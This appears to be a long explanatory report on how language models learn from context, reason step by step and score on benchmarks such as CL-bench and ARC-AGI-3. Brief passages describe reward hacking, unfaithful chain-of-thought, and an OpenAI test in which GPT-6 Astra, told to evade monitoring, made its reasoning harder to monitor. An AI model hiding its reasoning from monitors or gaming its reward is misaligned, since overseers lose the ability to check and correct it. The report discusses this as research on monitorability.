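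Models did best at applying written rules and worst at finding rules for themselves. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, but only 16.8% of those that required drawing conclusions from observational data. The ten models averaged 11.8% on tasks based on data or simulations. This counts against teaching models by example, because a learner who has only examples has to find the rule behind them.

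The scoring may make the models look worse than they are in use. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and the model must meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.92, its chance of passing an average task would be 0.92^16.6, or about 25%, which is close to GPT-5.1's score. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can follow most of what it has read and still fail three tasks in four. Dou and colleagues compared models only with one another, so it is unclear how a person with the same documents and no special training would score.

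GPT-5.1 and the other nine models are now old. A price-comparison site, AnotherWrapper (2026), listed Tencent's Hy3 first on CL-bench on 1 December, with 23.8%. But the list contained only three models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it does not show that progress has stopped. Some evidence from mid-2026 suggests that the problem is not easy to fix without changing the model itself. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods for helping models use unfamiliar material, and found limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. On *CLBench-V*, a related benchmark that includes images, the best of six models scored about 0.28 out of 1. It is still unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 learn from unfamiliar documents.

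### When examples make answers worse

Examples can also worsen a model's performance. In its January 2025 report on R1, one of the first openly available reasoning models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance. It advised users to describe the problem and the desired form of the answer without giving examples. OpenAI recommends that users of its reasoning models try a prompt without examples first and add some if necessary.

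A likely reason is that these models already have a better method than the examples show. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for any line of thought that leads to correct answers, usually on problems without solved examples. If a user adds three problems with two-line solutions, the model may imitate their brevity or follow a method that doesn't suit the new problem. GPT-3 could gain more from examples because it was not trained to follow instructions.

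Examples also contain accidental patterns. Suppose a company wants a model to mark customer messages as urgent if someone could get hurt, and its three examples of urgent messages all happen to be about faulty heaters. The examples fit the intended rule, but also the rule "heaters are urgent". *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested this kind of problem by changing the wording or type of text in the examples while keeping every answer correct. Accuracy often fell substantially on sentiment, logic and mathematics tasks, particularly for smaller models and harder tasks. On one set of film reviews, some models did worse with the altered examples than with none.

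People are also misled by unrepresentative examples, so this alone does not separate models from human students. Stronger evidence of a difference is that better training has made examples less necessary. If a clear instruction gets the same result, the model already had the skill, and the examples were only a way of asking for it. Examples are still useful for things that are hard to put into words, such as a company's writing style, and for information the model lacks. DeepSeek's warning was about a model that is nearly two years old, and it may not apply to every newer one.

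### What is left when the context ends

A person who learns a skill from examples usually keeps it, but a model has to read the examples again in the next conversation. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Çinli teknoloji devinden çapıcı yapay zeka tespiti*, Tencent says that even a model that scored 100% on the company's own benchmark, CL-bench, would forget everything it had learned once the context closed. Tencent considers making that knowledge permanent the larger problem.

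In the Kalamang study, Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's translated sentences, so that it no longer needed them in its prompt. The fine-tuning took about an hour on one graphics processor. The small model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt. It did worse than Gemini when translating into English (28.6 against 33.1).

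Within a single context, models can improve with experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which is separate from Tencent's similarly named benchmark, measures this with six series of related tasks. In one, a model plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent whose fixed strategy it can learn to exploit. The benchmark compares each system with the same system when its memory is cleared after every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept the earlier tasks in its context, closed about 24% of the gap between its score without memory and a reference ceiling. GPT-5.4 closed about 19% in the same way and 22% with a dedicated memory program, though its overall score was lower with the program. These gains are modest, and there is no human score yet for comparison.

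Somewhat newer models also improved between attempts in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). Claude Opus 5 completed 42.2% of the work in a first trial and 47.7% in a second, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 went from 27.0% to 40.2%. Both used many more tokens the second time, which may explain part of the improvement. Extra tokens are a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Terra, which rose from 27.8% to 33.2% while using about 4% more.

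In-context learning therefore supports the claim that language models are general in one respect, since a single set of weights can take on many tasks that its developers never trained it for separately, including some that depend on new facts or arbitrary rules. Under the learning definition of AGI, it also matters whether the model learned a skill or recalled it. Adding examples to a prompt does not make the underlying model more capable. The experiments also give little reason to think that a model can build one lesson on another, as a student does over a school year, unless something outside the context preserves what it has learned.

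## What do step-by-step reasoning and practice add?

Language models can write out their steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) and practise on problems whose answers a computer can check (reinforcement learning), much as students show their working and do exercises. Both methods raised scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about how far the gains extend and whether the written steps show how a model reaches its answer.

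### Chain-of-thought prompting

An ordinary few-shot prompt gives example questions with only their answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps leading to each answer. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model answered 27. When the same example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

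Given eight examples of step-by-step solutions, the largest version of Google's PaLM model improved its score from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights didn't benefit, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. Scores on problems that needed only one step improved very little or fell.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table gives results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic benchmark.

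| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The added sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do the sums. The prompt brought out that ability, as examples often do. It did not help with some other kinds of question. On a test of common sense, the same model's score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

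### Why written steps help

A Transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), which limits how many operations it can do one after another before it produces the next token. If it writes out an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and later passes through the layers can use it.

Suppose someone swaps pairs of cups in a row of five, 1,000 times. A model that answers immediately has to work out the final order within its layers, whereas one that writes down the order after every swap has to work out only one swap at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a Transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve if it writes T steps, but that without written steps it can solve only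 problems that split into parts it can handle in parallel. They also trained small networks on shuffling problems like the cup problem, and the shallow ones failed without written steps and succeeded with them.

For step-by-step reasoning to add much, the number of steps has to grow quickly enough with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can compute, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these are roughly 10 steps and 1,000 steps. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

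An experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this explanation. They had models write a row of dots before answering, which gave them extra computation but no way to record an intermediate result. The models did about as well as they did without any steps. Having them write the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A prompt can only bring out steps that a model is already inclined to write. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it can make useful steps more common. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1, but DeepSeek described its own in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model and giving it no human-written solutions to imitate. Each round of training had four steps:

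1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with its reasoning first and its answer after.
2. A program scored each attempt on whether its answer was right or its code passed the tests, and on whether it followed the required format.
3. The program compared each score r with the other scores for the same question, by calculating A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training procedure adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, within limits that prevented sudden changes.

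For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew much longer, though the scoring did not reward length. The model began to check its work and try alternatives, and it used the word "wait" more often.

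It is uncertain how much of this was new. DeepSeek's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so the model had already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, allowing both several attempts and the same total number of tokens. The two did about equally well on one standard mathematics benchmark, which suggests that practice had mainly made models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. The reasoning models did clearly better on AIME problems. This could mean that they had gained something more on harder problems, or that the ordinary models had been trained on fewer of the newer questions.

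The method works best when checks are quick and hard to exploit. If a second model scores essays by imitating people's ratings, the model in training may learn to raise its scores without writing better essays, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek used such preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 rounds in the final stage of training R1, the version it released for general use. Slow checks also limited the training, and R1 improved little at software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

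Current models still combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, but they may write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. The term normally means running the same layers several times before producing a token. That would be another way around the limit on depth, and the repeated passes would leave no text to read.

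### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues questioned how general these gains were. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. The models included DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

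The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs means moving the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the others on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

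The models had to list every move, and *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Apple allowed at most 64,000 tokens, so no model could have written out the solution for 15 discs, however well it understood the puzzle. In the River Crossing puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen also found that some of these puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, they can be solved only for five pairs or fewer, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Apple had tested six or more pairs and counted the models' answers as failures.

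Both criticisms were correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the criticisms don't explain the main result. Models started to fail at Hanoi with seven or eight discs, where the solution takes only a few thousand tokens, and at River Crossing with three pairs, where it takes 11 moves. Lawsen accepted that the Hanoi failures came well before the token limit, and suggested that models were cutting long answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, an error that cutting the answer short can't explain.

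Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise that was probably in their training data. But it does show that a model's failure to list all 32,767 moves doesn't mean it can't produce a method for finding them.

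The critic Gary Marcus is unimpressed by the replies to Apple. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes Lawsen's paper, most of which Claude Opus wrote, as a joke full of errors, and argues that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms. He also cites a Tufts University study in which robot-control models related to language models solved a three-block version of Hanoi at most 34% of the time and never solved a four-block version. A hybrid with a conventional planner solved them 95% and 78% of the time. Those results concern robots, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest language models reason. The practical disagreement is smaller than the tone suggests, because a model that writes and runs a program also relies on a conventional algorithm.

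### Is the failure in planning or in carrying out the plan?

If a model listed all 31 moves for five discs correctly 95% of the time, and its error rate per move stayed the same, it would list all 255 moves for eight discs correctly about 66% of the time. R1 completed the eight-disc puzzle 18% of the time, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of failure separately from planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, but without written reasoning, even the best model in one group made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and fell further if the context contained the model's earlier mistakes.

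Written reasoning removed that second effect and let models complete many more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without it, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. This would also explain why Apple found that supplying the method didn't help, since the models may already have known it.

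Later tests on Hanoi reproduced the collapse, but their explanations differ. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that no answers were cut off under a 30,000-token limit, so length was not the main problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) relabelled the discs in random order to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed, in a pattern consistent with small random errors building up. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributes the sharp collapse on Hanoi to models losing track of the puzzle's state.

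A harness can prevent most of these errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to the model covered one move and included only the information needed for it. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out badly formatted answers. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

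1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error, and a lead of four would give about 99%. Small models without reasoning training were good enough for the task. However, people had divided it into steps in advance, so the experiment shows that models can execute a very long plan but doesn't show whether they can devise one.

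These results show that a model can know a method without carrying it out reliably, which matters for long jobs. They do not support the claim that models cannot reason past a fixed level of difficulty. None of the tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which have helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

### Do the written steps show the model's reasoning?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time.

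A second test checks the model's own explanation of its decision. If the explanation for rejecting a loan application is that the applicant's income was too low, researchers can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes this approach and suggests also using it in training, to reward models for explanations that predict their behaviour. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the steps they removed or changed.

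*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one comparison it describes, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one type of hint. Difficulty also seems to matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but can be "performative" when the model already has an answer and keeps writing.

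The work on depth would predict this. A model can solve an easy problem within its layers and then write any plausible explanation, but when a problem needs more steps than the model has layers, it has to write out intermediate results. OpenAI's tests of Astra also suggest this. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because it had more control over what it wrote on simpler tasks. It still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. If models do more of their computation internally, as recurrent depth would allow, their text may reveal less about how they solve even hard problems.

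### Human-like thinking and correct answers

Unfaithful reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, and reasoning that looks human is not always the most effective. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese while reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell slightly. An early version of R1, trained first on a few thousand examples of human-style reasoning, scored 59.0% on the AIME, while R1-Zero scored 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples, and further training brought R1 to 79.8%. They also argue that copying people can limit a model's performance, because written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

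Wei and colleagues left open whether a network that writes such steps is "actually" reasoning, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. The economic and learning definitions of AGI do not depend on the answer, but the amount of practice matters under the learning definition. R1-Zero needed millions of scored attempts to become good at competition mathematics, far more than a student could make during their schooling.

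## Can models work out unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people?

On the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of how efficiently models work out unfamiliar tasks, the strongest models of late 2026 can learn a new computer game in fewer moves than a typical successful person. In the spring of 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. How far this improvement is evidence of general intelligence depends on how much similar practice the models had in training and on what the test software lets them remember between moves.

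### Skill that training can buy

The test is based on François Chollet's view, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, not skill itself. A high score on a fixed task may reflect knowledge or practice data that developers supplied rather than the program's ability to learn. Similarly, a tourist with a phrasebook can order a meal in Hungarian without having learned the language, but can't answer a waiter's question that the book doesn't cover.

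Chollet's measure therefore accounts for the learner's prior knowledge and practice, and for how much the new situations differ from the old ones. Prior knowledge is hard to measure, so the ARC tests try to equalise it. Their puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which consists of basic expectations, for example that objects persist and can collide, and that one shape can be inside another. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge.

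Even so, training can make a model good at the ARC puzzles themselves. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a model with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format, a single model solved about 17%. The system is not generally intelligent, since it can only do ARC puzzles.

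### A grid puzzle, and how models caught up

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. A simple puzzle of this type might go as follows:

- The first pair begins with a red square of nine cells, a blue line of three cells and a single green cell, on a black background. Only the red square remains in the second grid.
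- The next pair begins with an irregular blue shape of twelve cells and two small red shapes. Only the blue shape remains.
- The new grid has a green L-shape of seven cells, a red line of four and a blue square of four.

The first pair fits both "keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape". The second pair rules out "keep the red shape", so the answer is the green L on a black background. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one would not help.

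In the first formal competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its programmers had written. Larger language models did not match human performance either. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-1 from late 2024, but models without reasoning training still did poorly on it in March 2026.

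ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each on average, compared with 30 seconds for those in ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize (2025), ordinary language models scored 0% at its launch and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6 Astra.

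ARC Prize believes that some of this improvement also comes from training. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would leave few puzzles unfamiliar to the model. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. It doesn't show whether Google put them there on purpose, or how much they raised the score.

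### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one game in which the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and then line up the container to reproduce a picture in the corner.

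A player therefore has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. ARC Prize required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It published 25 of the games as demonstrations and kept 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics.

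To compare models with people, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of the ten completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and an average person might not solve them all. momom2, an online commenter who read the whole paper, objects that ARC Prize does not analyse how many people solve each game or what people would score on average.

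That objection also affects the human baseline, which ARC Prize calculates separately for each level. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level, so it represents a typical successful player. If there are two middle players, ARC Prize uses the higher count. It originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the change was made so that one unusually efficient run would no longer set the standard.

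If the baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

S = (h / a)^2

up to a maximum of 1.15. Squaring the ratio punishes trial and error, since a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. Time spent reasoning does not count as an action. Later levels also carry more weight. In a five-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that completes three levels of an invented game might score as follows:

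| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 45 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The model's score for the game is 3.42 / 15, or 22.8%. The overall result is the average across all games, so it isn't the share of games the model solved. A system would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on 63% of the games and made no progress on the rest.

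### Scores from March to December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at the launch, 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by these two newer models to find out why they failed. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and wasted its moves acting on that mistake.

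Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows. The Standard harness and the provider adapter are two versions of the software that connects a model to the games.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
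| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figure for Opus 4.8, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives those for the last three models. *ARC Prize 2026* also reports results from a separate competition for programs that anyone can download and run offline. The best of these programs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, though their creators built them specifically for the tests.

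Practice on similar games may also explain part of the rise in the commercial models' scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize had made the format public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize, however, credited the gain to better reasoning.

Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to the sceptical explanation. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the results can't show how Anthropic trained the model. They also aren't direct evidence about Astra,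 whose score was twice as high.

### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from the same model and the same 55 private games. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a turn has four steps:

1. The harness sends Astra the current picture of the game, along with what Astra has written in its earlier replies.
2. Astra reasons privately and then writes a reply, which can include notes and has to end with an action.
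3. The harness carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. It carries the written reply forward, so Astra keeps only what it chose to write down.

The provider adapter uses two features of OpenAI's service. One preserves Astra's private reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders cannot read. The other, called compaction, condenses long conversations so that Astra can continue from its earlier work.

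ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The costs are for a full run through the games, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
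| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably comes from how the adapter maintains the rest of the conversation. Neither company has published a test that separates the two features.

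Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with the Standard harness when it used no reasoning effort as when it used low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, it did more of its working in the written reply, which the harness keeps.

The dispute over harnesses began in July 2026, before Astra existed, when OpenAI complained that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI ran its own test with the reasoning kept and compaction turned on, the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize defended its single set-up as the way to compare companies fairly. But Chollet accepted general-purpose settings if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games.

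The distinction is sensible. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the harness had supplied strategies that worked only on some games. OpenAI's adapter contains no such strategies, and it helped across private games that OpenAI had not seen.

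Any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can use the same features as the adapter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, which is true in the sense that Anthropic can't run Claude on it. Google's score of 97.5% shows that a second company has an equivalent.

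The Next Web also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold increase between successive models.

### Is retained reasoning like human memory?

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* likens the provider adapter to a person remembering what they have just tried. The comparison is fair because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember their thinking from one key press to the next. To put a person in the position of a model in the Standard harness, an experimenter would have to erase the person's memory after each move and return only their notes.

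The match isn't exact, because a person who has made 200 moves has forgotten most of the screens, while software can keep much of the earlier conversation word for word. ARC Prize's Standard harness also usefully tests whether a model can recognise which facts it will need later. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well with written notes.

The provider adapter is the better setup for testing whether a model learns a new game as efficiently as a person. The Standard harness gives every model the same help, so it is better for comparing models from different companies. Neither tests whether a model keeps a skill permanently, because preserved reasoning is only part of the context.

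### Fewer moves at a higher price

With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that models might one day solve the games, but only with much more exploration than people need. It found that models tend either to miss how a game works or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people.

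Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to describe a sequence of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. In another, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

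A model's written reasoning does not always reliably show how it reached an answer. These notes are better evidence than most, because they are all that Astra keeps from one move to the next in the Standard harness, and a wrong or irrelevant note would lead to bad moves. They also describe how separate facts about the controls fit together, a description Opus 4.7 lacked in the painting game.

In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where the guards would go. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program.

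People were much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game attempted, and another $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, roughly 19 times what a person would receive for completing one. ARC Prize also estimates that a tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, but this isn't directly comparable to the price of using Astra, which also covers hardware, staff and profit.

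Whether Astra learned "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on which resource is counted. Astra needed less experience of the game than people did, which is what ARC-AGI-3 measures, but it was less cost-efficient. The count of actions also leaves out everything before the first move, including Astra's pretraining and any practice on similar games. Chollet's definition does include prior experience, and he tried to control for it by making the games unfamiliar. How well that control works depends on how new the games were to Astra, which outsiders cannot check without knowing what was in the training data. People also start with years of experience, perhaps including many hours of computer games.

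### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" at Astra's launch, but ARC Prize did not draw that conclusion from its own test. It called Astra a noticeable step forward and said the model had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3. But Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reports. ARC Prize gives two main reasons. First, it said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Second, the games are small and closed, whereas the real world is open-ended and far more complex. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the goal is fixed, and the format never changes.

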